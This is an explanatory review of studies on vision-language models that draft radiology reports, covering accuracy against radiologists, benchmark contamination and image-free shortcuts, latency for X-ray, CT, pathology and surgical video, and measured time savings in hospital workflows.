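Several things make the radiologists look worse than they are. Their reports had a median length of five words, and the software that extracted findings counted anything unmentioned as missed, even a slightly enlarged heart that the radiologist saw and thought unimportant. CT also shows things that no X-ray can. From March 2024, a strike by junior doctors left board-certified radiologists covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. However, some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising their reports, which would make them look better. One of the five authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

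The study also excluded 19 patients whose reports mentioned an earlier scan, so it cannot show how well AIRead describes changes between scans. No one edited the drafts, so the result reflects the model's performance alone.

### Scores earned without the image

Seoul's archived X-rays were unlikely to be in the models' training data, but public test sets often are, because developers train on internet material that includes them. This benchmark contamination can let a model score well by remembering answers instead of interpreting the images. MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive, is a common source of both test questions and training data, including MedGemma's. Schwartz and colleagues list possible training exposure as a limitation of their own work on MIMIC-CXR.

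Models can also pick up on patterns in how the questions are written. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, reported that leading models often answered medical image questions correctly with the image removed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images.

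Researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The model cannot draft reports from patients' X-rays because it cannot process images, so beating radiologists on this test is weak evidence that a model would perform well on real patients.

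Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That drop exaggerates the problem, because the filter removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck as well as those they answered through real shortcuts, and it keeps questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. The questions have five options, so 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.1's true visual skill probably lies between the two scores.

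When asked about images that had never been attached, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time. Asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro often invented a serious condition, such as a heart attack or skin cancer. If a hospital's software fails to attach an X-ray, a similar model could still produce a fluent draft report. Hospitals can easily test for this by sending the model a study without its image.

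Swapping the image is a more revealing test than removing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems (ones whose parameters anyone can download) 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They then repeated each question with an X-ray from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A system that relied on the image should change its answer. Four systems changed their answers on about half of the questions they had first got right. Another, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question.

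A version of MedGemma that received only the text scored 55% overall, higher than two of the systems that had the images. It scored 92% on the questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always said yes. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Most of these systems are small open models, weaker than the best commercial ones, but the swap test works on any model, and a buyer could ask for the result.

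*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026) also reports higher AUROC on text than on images. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Five open models reached 0.93 to 0.99 when they sorted written CT reports by finding, but the best of them reached only 0.82 on MR-ART, a set of brain scans with motion blur.

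### When the text and the image disagree

In a hospital the model receives text along with the image, and the text is sometimes wrong. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects eight models. They gave the models 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each with text from the patient's record, and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. Half were normal and half had exactly one of five abnormalities. They then replaced the text with that of a patient from the opposite group, or replaced the image and kept the text.

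Changing the text cut GPT-5's accuracy from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%, far below the 50% a coin toss would give. When the image was changed instead, both models still gave the original answer about as often as before. Both scored 83% with text alone, the same as with text and image together. With the image alone, they scored 67% and 68%. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

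The experiment is harsher than real life. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as the patient's history in some places and as a report of the radiological findings in others. If it was the report, a model that relied on it was relying on a radiologist's reading, which is reasonable. A drafting tool would not have today's report, but it would have the doctor's reason for the scan and the previous report, which can also mislead. For example, if the request reads "follow-up of left effusion" but the fluid has since drained, a model that relies on text may report an effusion that is no longer there. The drafts that copied the previous report in Liu and colleagues' test suggest the same weakness.

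In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five invented old reports, including ones for a brain MRI, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. To mislead the models, they gave normal reports to patients with abnormalities and abnormal reports to patients without them. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%, but MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71% despite its medical training.

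They also asked the same question in four wordings and measured how consistently each model answered, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two frontier models scored about 0.75, while Janus-Pro, a small open model, scored 0.05. Answering a yes-or-no question is much simpler than writing a report, and one archive of chest X-rays does not represent all of radiology. Even so, a hospital that changes its request form or prompt may need to test the model again.

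### Right answers without the evidence

Most image benchmarks give the model a picture already chosen because it shows the problem. A radiologist reading a CT or MRI scan has to find that picture among hundreds. MedFlowBench, described in *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026), tests this task. Models work as agents in professional viewing software, where they open the complete study, scroll through it, and zoom or adjust the display. They must then give an answer and show where the evidence is, for example by naming the slice and coordinates of a tumour. The benchmark checks both against expert annotations hidden from the model.

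Each model gets two scores. One counts the answer alone. The other counts it only if the evidence is also correct. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models tested, they came out as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

| Task | Answer only | Answer with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour type on MRI | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Response to brain tumour treatment, from two MRI studies | 0.37 | 0.08 |
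| Lung cancer on PET/CT | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Cancer spread in lymph node slides | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Brain tumours are large and easy to find, and scores on them were similar whether models were graded only on their final answers or also had to point to the tumour. On smaller or more scattered targets, most of the apparent skill disappeared when models had to show the location. On lung cancer, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for its answers but 0.03 once it had to point to the tumour.

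Some failures come from poor use of software rather than poor vision. Agents lost track of which scan they had open, or measured tumours from rough boxes drawn on the screen. An automatic tool for outlining tumours raised Gemini's evidence-backed score on lung cancer from 0.14 to 0.22, but tools that needed several steps did not reliably help. The main results include no radiologists, so it is unclear how strict the evidence rules would be for a human. A drafting product built for one scan type might do much better than a general agent.

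A draft report that correctly describes a finding but omits its location saves the radiologist little work. If a draft lists a 6 mm nodule without its location, the radiologist must search for it and may find nothing.

### The newest models on harder tests

General-purpose models have improved quickly on radiology cases. When the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases, in September 2025, the best model got about 30% right and radiologists got 83%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Gemini scored 51% and trainees 45%.

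The second version changed the scoring and requires models to state their confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On 200 cases, radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and Claude Fable 5 led the 16 models with 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the remaining gap is about knowing when to say "I don't know". Open models and those trained for medicine tried nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

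A model's draft report normally words guesses and certainties in the same way. A radiologist would probably check "possible small effusion" more carefully than "small effusion" if the model used "possible" only for uncertain findings.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven frontier systems 32 real cases that each contained a trap. They concluded that the models stop reading an image after the first finding, a mistake radiologists also make and call satisfaction of search. The cases were chosen to be hard, so the failure rate would not apply to routine work. But it is not unusual for an injured patient to have both a pneumothorax and a broken rib, and a model that reports only one of them can still score well on a test that asks about one finding per image.

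Axis Imaging News reported that Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only model tested to pass the short-case part of the exam that certifies British radiologists, and that frontier general models failed it. Harrison.ai, which made the model, ran the comparison. The company's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) also argues that most radiology models cover only chest X-rays and are rarely tested on such exams. Gemini, by contrast, reached near-expert accuracy on Radiology's Last Exam, which suggests that the ranking depends a lot on which exam is used.

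### From one hospital to the next

A score from a fair test on new images can still mislead, because the next hospital has different patients. In Seoul, CT confirmed 138 of the 160 pleural effusions that AIRead reported (86%), but 42% of the patients tested had an effusion. In a clinic where 5% have one, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right only about 31% of the time when it reported an effusion, and radiologists there would learn to distrust it.

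Reporting habits differ too. AIRead has a Korean maker, and its terse reports, with a median of ten words, look much like those Korean radiologists write. That may be partly why raters in Seoul liked them, and raters in Ohio might not. MedGemma performed close to the level of the radiologists in Seoul but did poorly on a different kind of image. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems with 12 questions about each of 20 wound photographs. MedGemma's larger version got 17.5% right, against 72.5% for ChatGPT. The graders marked any hedged answer as wrong, which lowered some of the scores, but hedging probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

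Retrospective results may deserve more trust than this suggests. Some findings hold across datasets. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their image-swap test on CheXpert, an archive from Stanford, every system fell into the same category as before. The Seoul comparison is close to real work in some respects, since its patients came through an ordinary emergency department and AIRead was compared with the reports that doctors had actually used. Tests can also understate a model's performance. The five models in Seoul lacked the earlier images and reports that helped Liu and colleagues' model.

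Poor test scores probably predict performance on real patients better than good ones do. A model that misses all nine pneumothoraces in an archive is unlikely to find them reliably in a hospital, so retrospective tests are an easy way to reject models. There is much less direct evidence that good scores hold up in live use. The Janus-Pro-CXR trial is a rare prospective test of a model that drafts reports, but it mainly measured how radiologists performed with the drafts.

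None of these studies tested the same version of a model first on archived cases and then on consecutive new patients, with independent readers counting clinically significant errors both times. That comparison would show how much of its test performance a model keeps in a working hospital.

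## Whether the models are fast enough for live clinical use

Even an accurate draft report is useless if it arrives after the radiologist has finished writing. Researchers who build faster models often describe latency (the time from sending an input to having a usable output) as a barrier to clinical use. Whether it is one depends on the task, because "real time" has at least three meanings in a hospital.

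### Three deadlines

A draft report only has to be ready before the radiologist opens the case. If an X-ray normally spends 20 minutes on the worklist, a model that takes 19 minutes causes no delay. The deadline is tighter in an emergency department, where a doctor may look at the image within a minute. If Hartford HealthCare goes ahead with its plan to show drafts to emergency doctors, those doctors will want them almost immediately.

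An emergency alert has to reach somebody within minutes, because a bleed in the brain can kill a patient while the scan waits in a queue. But it hardly matters whether the alert takes 3 seconds or 30, since a doctor still has to look at the scan and get to the bedside.

Guidance during surgery, endoscopy or ultrasound has by far the tightest deadline. Video at 25 frames a second delivers a new frame every 40 milliseconds. Software that outlines an artery on the surgeon's screen has to keep up, or the outline will lag behind the moving tissue.

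Ordinary reports take a long time mostly because they are waiting for people. *Route-and-Execute* (Vassef, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drop from 11.2 days to 2.7 with triage software, mentioned earlier, came from a simulation rather than live use. A faster computer would not have made the drop any larger.

### Adding up the delay

For a model that writes text, the latency is a sum:

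$$L = T_{\text{transfer}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{image}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + N \times t + T_{\text{return}}$$

The response time is the total time needed to send the image to the computer running the model, wait behind other jobs, encode the image, process the image tokens and prompt in the language model, generate the output, and display the text on the clinician's screen. Generation time is the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token, so a 200-token report at 50 tokens a second takes 4 seconds. For a single chest X-ray on a nearby machine, the other steps usually take little time.

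The exception is the queue. Suppose a server takes 4 seconds per report on average and is busy 90% of the time. In the simplest kind of queue, where requests arrive at random, job lengths vary at random and the server does one job at a time, the average time from request to finished report is

$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

A report spends 36 of those 40 seconds waiting. The average falls to 8 seconds when the server is 50% busy and rises to 80 seconds when it is 95% busy. Some reports take much longer than the average. When the server is 90% busy, the average is 40 seconds, but one report in 20 takes more than two minutes.

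Real servers should do better than this, because draft reports are roughly similar in length. If every job took exactly 4 seconds, the average would be 22 seconds instead of 40. Servers can also write several reports at once. It takes about 810 four-second jobs an hour to keep a server 90% busy, which is more chest X-rays than most hospitals take in a day. Long delays are mainly a risk for a company that serves many hospitals from one place, or for a model that spends much longer on each case. At a minute per case, 54 cases an hour keep the server 90% busy, and the average delay in the simple queue is ten minutes.

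### Three seconds for a chest X-ray

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing from hospital use. Its 1-billion-parameter model, Janus-Pro-CXR, drafts a report in 1 to 2 seconds on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060, a graphics card sold mainly for games. In the prospective study of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, the model ran on a separate computer on the local network. The hospital's system sent it the X-ray and a basic history, and the radiologist copied and pasted the draft into the reporting software. All of this took about three seconds.

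Junior radiologists who worked without drafts averaged 148 seconds per report. The model's three seconds are 2% of that, so a faster model would hardly shorten the whole job. Techniques like the parallel generation in ECHO reduce the largest part of the model's running time, but they would save little time on chest X-rays.

The study's conditions kept the computing load light. Its main group included only patients with a single frontal X-ray and no earlier images, and a model that also receives the previous X-ray and report has more to process. Only half of the twenty radiologists had the tool, too few to create much of a queue. But even if a draft took ten times as long in a busy hospital, it would be ready in half a minute.

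### CT scans

With CT, the steps before the model starts writing take longer. An uncompressed scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels, is about 157 megabytes. Sending it takes about 13 seconds at 100 megabits per second and just over one second at 1 gigabit per second.

A CT scan also makes a very long prompt. In *Resolution Meets Reduction*, Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) found that one scan can produce tens of thousands of image tokens, up to 65,536 in their largest setting. At a hypothetical speed of 5,000 prompt tokens a second, a language model would take about 13 seconds to process 65,536 tokens. Their projectors compressed the tokens by as much as 64 times, which would leave 1,024 tokens and cut the processing time to about 0.2 seconds.

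Compression may discard detail that matters, but the loss seems smaller than one might expect. With the number of tokens held fixed, cropping the scan to the relevant part of the body improved detection of abnormalities in 19 of 20 settings, while using sharper images did not help on average. Cropping requires another program to outline the organs first, which adds some time. The detection score counts only whether a report mentions each of 18 or 30 common abnormalities, so it would not show whether compression caused errors in the reported size or position of a nodule.

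*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and passes every image token to the language model, along with its position in the body. Its reports scored 0.59 on the same chest CT collection, CT-RATE, against 0.495 for the best compressed model. But its training also used different data and a further stage of reinforcement learning, so the extra tokens may not explain the gap.

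*HSENet* (2025) describes a model that writes a CT report in 3.6 seconds and answers a question about a scan in 1.1 seconds. The paper reports a 264-fold speed-up over a radiologist, based on a reporting time of about 950 seconds. That time comes from a separate study, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to check the model's report. On latency alone, 3.6 seconds is short enough for a draft report or an emergency alert.

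### Models that think longer or search the image

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from models that reason at length before they answer, and their delays are long enough to matter. In *RVLM* (Mayumu, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash writes code, crops and enhances the image, and prompts itself with questions about the result over several rounds. The system took 29 seconds for one chest X-ray and 67 and 95 seconds for two brain MRI cases, each consisting of single slices instead of the full scan. On the X-ray, it reported abnormal markings throughout both lungs that the radiologist's report did not mention.

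Only 10 of 16 runs on the MRI cases finished. If a hospital's software retried after each failure, about 5% of cases would still have no result after three attempts, and those attempts could take five minutes. The system is a research prototype, and its developers attribute the failures to engineering problems that they can fix. But a process with many steps has more places to fail than a single pass through a model.

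More reasoning does not always improve accuracy either. *PathoJev* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about whole-slide images, which are scans of entire tissue slides. With its reasoning mode on, the general model Qwen3.5-9B took 82 seconds per question instead of 0.2, and its average accuracy fell from 58.6% to 47.7%. It received only a thumbnail of each slide, so there may have been little for it to reason about. On close-up images of tissue, reasoning raised accuracy slightly, from 57.1% to 59.7%, but added about a minute per question.

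Their own model processes the slide once and reads off the probability of each permitted answer instead of generating text. This made it nine times faster than SlideChat, an earlier slide model that took 0.36 seconds. The approach would suit an emergency alert, which needs only a yes or no.

All these pathology times cover only the last step. Before it can answer, PathoJev has to cut the slide into 512-by-512-pixel patches and run each one through an encoder. A slide 50,000 pixels on a side has about 9,500 patches, and although many are blank glass, the preparation probably takes longer than the answer.

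The slowest results come from models that have to find the evidence themselves. In *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), general models looked for breast cancer on whole slides by scoring large tiles, zooming in on the most suspicious and repeating this at higher magnification. In a timing test on five slides, GPT-5.2 averaged 20.7 minutes per slide and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 46.8. At the highest magnification, each model's search reached only about 2% of the tiles that contained tumour, but the search kept so few tiles at each step that even perfect scoring would have reached only about 3%. Keeping more tiles would find more cancer but take longer. The researchers skipped the widest search for Gemini because the wait for its remote service was too long.

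For most pathology, 47 minutes is fast enough, since the laboratory needs hours to prepare the slide. The exception is the frozen section, where a surgeon sends tissue to the laboratory during an operation and typically waits about 20 minutes to learn whether it is cancer. A model that takes 20 minutes to search the slide is too slow for that.

### Live video

Software can already keep up with surgical video if its output is simple. *ATLAS* (2026) presents a model that outlines organs and instruments in every frame. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, tested SKiT, which recognises the current phase of a prostate operation. The model in *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) estimates the distance to each point in a keyhole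 surgeon's view. None of the three is a VLM. Xiang and Heiselman (2026), in *SurgStreamer*, compared a VLM with their own system on a task closer to conversation, in which a surgeon asks to be told when something happens, such as a certain instrument appearing.

| Model | Output | Time per frame | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Outlines of anatomy and instruments | 3.8–13.2 ms | Nvidia H100 |
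| SKiT | Phase of the operation | 10.5 ms (321 ms without a graphics card) | Graphics card |
| Depth model | Distance map | 38.4 ms | Nvidia A100 |
| SurgStreamer | Alert for a requested event | About 10 ms | Nvidia RTX 5070 |
| OneStreamer-4B (VLM) | Alert for a requested event | 340–740 ms | Nvidia RTX 5070 |

The depth model meets the 40-millisecond limit, which leaves 1.6 milliseconds for other delays, but it misses the 33-millisecond limit for video at 30 frames a second. The H100 and A100 are data-centre processors, which few operating theatres have. The model times also exclude delays from the camera, video decoder and cables, and from the screen, which can add up to 17 milliseconds if it refreshes 60 times a second.

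The VLM takes 8 to 18 times too long to process every frame. If a model that needs 340 milliseconds per frame tried, after a minute of video it would be analysing what the camera showed at the seventh second, and the delay would keep growing. Developers therefore skip frames. Xiang and Heiselman gave every system one frame a second. *SurgOnAir* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter VLM that narrates operations using two frames a second.

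Skipping frames keeps the model up to date but makes it miss short events. If a polyp is in view for half a second as the doctor withdraws the endoscope, a model that receives one frame a second has a 50% chance of receiving no image of it.

Whether the remaining delay matters depends on what the output is for. An instrument moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 2 millimetres in 40 milliseconds and nearly 4 centimetres in 740 milliseconds, so a VLM cannot safely mark the spot where the surgeon should cut. Likewise, an instruction to tilt an ultrasound probe is wrong if the operator has already moved it. But a remark that the operation has entered its next phase is still useful a second or two late. *SurgStream* (2026) makes the same distinction when it trains a surgical VLM to respond within a window of acceptable times instead of at one exact moment.

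For remarks of this kind, accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. OneStreamer finishes each update before the next one-second frame arrives, but without further training it raised an alert in every test clip where the surgeon had asked about an object that was not there. After training on surgical video, it was much better at avoiding false alerts but detected none of the phase changes. SurgStreamer scored 0.68 on a combined measure of missed and false alerts, against 0.54 for the best version of the VLM, which read SurgStreamer's text description of the scene instead of the video.

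SurgStreamer's correct alerts came a median of one second after the event. Most of that delay was deliberate, because the system reports an instrument only after it has stayed in view for two seconds. Shortening the delay would take more reliable instrument recognition rather than a faster computer. SurgStreamer's lead disappeared at three other hospitals, where one video-trained version of the VLM scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

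He and colleagues instead measured how often the narration named a new tool or action within 1.5 seconds of its appearance in the video. SurgOnAir did so in 68.4% of clips, and Hulu-Med, a medical VLM not built for live video, in 27.3%. In the remaining clips, nearly a third, SurgOnAir named the change late or not at all. The 1.5-second limit is in video time, so it excludes any computing delay.

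The fast models, like the slow ones, lose accuracy at new hospitals. SKiT takes a hundredth of a second per frame. Versions trained in Milan and Beijing labelled 87% and 89% of frames correctly on local operations, but only 72% and 63% on operations in London, where surgeons do the steps in a different order.

### Local or remote computers

A hospital can run a small model on its own computer or send images to a larger one elsewhere. With a local model, images transfer quickly, requests don't wait behind those of other customers, patient data stays in the building, and the system works when the internet connection fails. A remote model can be far larger, and the general models that did best on Radiology's Last Exam are available only as remote services. But the hospital then depends on the provider's capacity, and the delay can change from hour to hour.

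Small models trained for one job lose less accuracy than their size suggests. Radiologists scored Janus-Pro-CXR's drafts at 3.2 out of 5 and those of GPT-4o, a much larger remote model, at 1.7. The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on reports from the same 27 hospitals that supplied the test cases, and GPT-4o is now old. In eye care, *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest version of the retinal model ReVision graded diabetic eye disease better than an older model that needs ten times as much computation. ReVision matches photographs to descriptions and does not write reports. Its larger versions did even better, so size still matters when the training data are the same.

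For chest X-ray drafts, speed is therefore a weak reason to choose a local model, since a local or remote model would normally finish in time. Privacy and poor connections are better reasons. The case for local computing is much stronger for live video, because sending each frame to a distant data centre and back can use up the available 40 milliseconds before the model starts processing it.

### When the output is late or missing

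Most published timings are averages or typical values, which do not show the occasional very slow cases that disrupt a department. SKiT's 10.5 milliseconds per frame is a mean, as are the minutes per slide for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The three seconds for Janus-Pro-CXR is a single approximate figure, so it does not show whether one draft in a hundred took a minute.

These figures don't include outages. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could all fall on one night. If the model runs locally, a failure affects one hospital. If it runs on a remote service, a failure affects every customer at once, including small hospitals with no radiologist on site. Timing studies also tend to leave out cases that never finished, which makes a system look faster and more reliable than it would be on the ward.

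The studies contain little about what staff do when a model's output doesn't arrive. A missing draft report is fairly simple to handle. The radiologist sees an empty template and dictates as before, though the software needs a rule for drafts that arrive halfway through dictation. After months of relying on drafts, a department might also have too few radiologists on a shift to manage without them.

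Missing alerts are more dangerous because they go unnoticed. A triage tool normally sends no alert when it finds nothing wrong, and it also sends none when it has crashed. After a crash, staff would keep working through the list, believing the software had already moved any brain bleeds to the top. If the tool marked each scan it had checked, staff could tell a crash from a scan with no findings.

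## Whether draft reports fit the hospital's workflow and save time

A draft report that is ready in three seconds saves no time if the radiologist has to fetch it from another computer or takes longer to correct it than to dictate a new one. Researchers have timed radiologists with and without AI help in at least six studies. The reported time savings per chest X-ray range from 8% to 73%, mostly because the studies were run differently. In ordinary hospital work, the saving per X-ray is probably closer to 15%.

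### Getting images in and text out

Scanners, PACS and most imaging software exchange pictures through DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that sets the file format and the way machines send files. A DICOM file holds the image and a header, a list of labelled fields such as the patient's number, the type of scanner, the body part, the view, and the accession number that identifies the examination. A routing program reads the header of each new file and applies the hospital's rules. For example, if the header lists an X-ray unit and the chest, the program might send a copy of the file to the drafting model.

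If a radiographer leaves the machine set to "abdomen" while taking a chest X-ray, the image header is wrong, so the rule that sends chest X-rays to the AI system doesn't apply and the radiologist finds no draft. Drafts are also missing for views the AI system doesn't accept. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, excluded side-on, oblique and apical chest X-rays because its AI system did not process them.

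The patient's history and old reports are stored in the electronic health record, which usually sends text by a different standard, HL7. The software has to match the two streams by accession number and then put the draft into the report for the same examination.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how draft reports reach radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. When an X-ray is finished, a server receives the images, the reason for the examination, the procedure name, the radiologist's name and one earlier study for comparison. The software fits both examinations into a single square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each gets only half the space, with the new one on the right and the old one on the left. The model's text then appears in the fields of a PowerScribe template,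 which the radiologist can select or ignore. The server logs every draft, final report and reporting time, so the hospital can later check what radiologists changed.

Text from the record can arrive too late to be useful. The Northwestern team also used the drafts to flag urgent cases, and six of the flags that led to a phone call turned out not to meet the team's criteria because the patient's location or the reading of an earlier scan had reached the record late.

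In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, the model ran on a separate computer and radiologists copied each draft across by hand. Copying is quick, but a radiologist can paste a draft into the wrong patient's report. The set-up also adds a window to a screen already crowded with separate applications for images, clinical information, AI tools and dictation. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) describes this crowding as a burden on radiologists.

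### From dictating to editing

Senior radiologists in teaching hospitals have long edited drafts written by trainees. Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Healthcare AI*, showed 13 radiologists and other clinicians a mock-up of an AI drafting tool and asked what would make it useful. A radiologist who helped design it said she usually looks at a senior trainee's report and signs it, while a junior's report may be so weak that she dictates her own. The researchers also asked how many drafts in ten the radiologists would be willing to correct. Nearly all said one or fewer. A trainee said three, because the draft would make them more confident even if it saved no work.

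Some arithmetic explains why they were so strict. Suppose the radiologist examines the image equally carefully either way. Without a draft, dictation takes *D* seconds. With one, checking the text takes *C* seconds, and in a share *p* of cases the radiologist also has to correct it, which takes *E* seconds more:

$$\text{time saved per report} = D - (C + pE)$$

In a hypothetical example, dictating a report takes 40 seconds, checking a draft takes 15 and correcting it takes another 50. The tool then saves an average of 20 seconds per report if one draft in ten needs correcting, and no time if half do.

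The real share of drafts accepted without edits may be nearer to half than to a tenth. Eun Kyoung Hong, then at Mass General Brigham, gave five radiologists drafts for 756 public chest X-rays, written by KARA-CXR, a model from the Korean company Kakao Brain. According to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), the radiologists accepted 68.9% of the drafts without edits when the X-ray was normal and 52.6% when it showed disease. With the invented timings above, that would save about nine seconds on a normal X-ray and one second on an abnormal one.

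Acceptance also rose during the experiment, from 54.6% of drafts to 60.2%, and the average time to read and report fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3. These figures appear to compare the start of the experiment with the end. The radiologists had drafts throughout, so the figures measure growing familiarity with the tool, although the news release presents the 25% drop in reporting time as time saved by AI drafts. The model did not change, so unless the later X-rays were easier, the radiologists had either learned where the drafts were reliable or begun checking them less.

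Radiologists at Northwestern edited the drafts heavily. They changed, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 the model had written for a typical chest X-ray, and about 63 for a typical X-ray of another body part. Huang and colleagues found no sign that the drafts saved less time on the other body parts. Rewriting most of a draft may still be quicker than starting from a blank template, or many of the edits may have been trivial changes of wording.

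All the radiologists Yildirim and colleagues interviewed preferred bullet points to prose for the findings, and one said that deleting a wrong bullet is much easier than editing a paragraph. Some wanted to keep writing the impression themselves, since it contains the judgement that the treating doctor relies on. KARA-CXR drafted only the findings, so the radiologist still has to dictate the impression. Rad AI, an American company, sells software that writes the impression from the radiologist's dictated findings, without interpreting the image. The company says this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, Imaging Technology News reports.

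Drafts might be worth having even where they save little time. One interviewee said that a simple X-ray takes ten seconds to read but having to say all the words is "painful". Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) therefore measured how mentally demanding seven radiologists found reading 50 abdominal CT scans with a system that drafts text on 63 possible findings, as well as their agreement and confidence.

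### Timing radiologists with real patients

Huang and colleagues ran the largest published study of X-ray drafts in live care, from November 2023 to April 2024. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists reported shortly before they first used the tool. Four in five were chest X-rays. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be between about 8 and 51 seconds.

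The researchers did not randomly choose which X-rays got a draft, so something else could have made the radiologists faster. They also timed colleagues in the same sections who did not use the model and found no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation.

The study doesn't address the possibility that radiologists chose easier cases. They decided when to select the draft template, while the comparison X-rays were a consecutive series that included both easy and hard cases. The analysis also excluded anyone who had used drafts on fewer than ten X-rays, including people who tried the tool and gave up on it. Both choices would make the tool look better than it is for an average radiologist.

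Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists issued corrections, called addenda, to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the others. Addenda are so rare that comparing them would reveal only a large change in quality.

The paper reports that the tool saved "over 63" hours of documentation, but an average saving of 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports comes to nearly 98 hours. The paper also estimates a drop from 79 radiologist shifts to 67, which is consistent with the higher figure if a shift lasts eight hours.

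Carey (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, summarises the group's later CT study, prepared for RSNA's 2025 meeting. It covered 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain or abdomen. The researchers matched scans reported using a draft between January and April 2025 to earlier scans reported by the same radiologists. Drafts cut reporting time by an estimated 5.7 minutes per scan, or nearly a quarter, which implies that a CT report had taken about 24 minutes. The addendum rate did not change.

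That is almost 12 times the saving on an X-ray, and it fits with the interviews by Yildirim and colleagues, in which radiologists mainly wanted help with scans that have many slices. But 5.7 minutes seems a lot to save on dictation alone. The drafts may also have shortened the time radiologists spent looking at the scans. That would be good if the model led them quickly to the abnormality, but bad if they skipped parts of the scan it had called normal. Because use was voluntary, radiologists may again have used the drafts more on easier scans. The evidence so far is a conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than the X-ray study.

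Bai and colleagues ran the only trial here that assigned drafts at random. They split twenty junior radiologists with one to three years' experience into a group that received Janus-Pro-CXR's drafts and a group that worked alone. One radiologist from each group reported on each of the 296 patients. The average time from opening the X-ray to finishing the report was 120.6 seconds with drafts and 147.6 without, a saving of 18.3%. On X-rays with three or more findings, the saving was 16.4%.

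Report quality improved slightly. Expert raters gave the assisted reports 4.36 out of 5 and the unassisted reports 4.12. When the experts chose between the two reports on a patient, at least three preferred the assisted one in 54.3% of cases.

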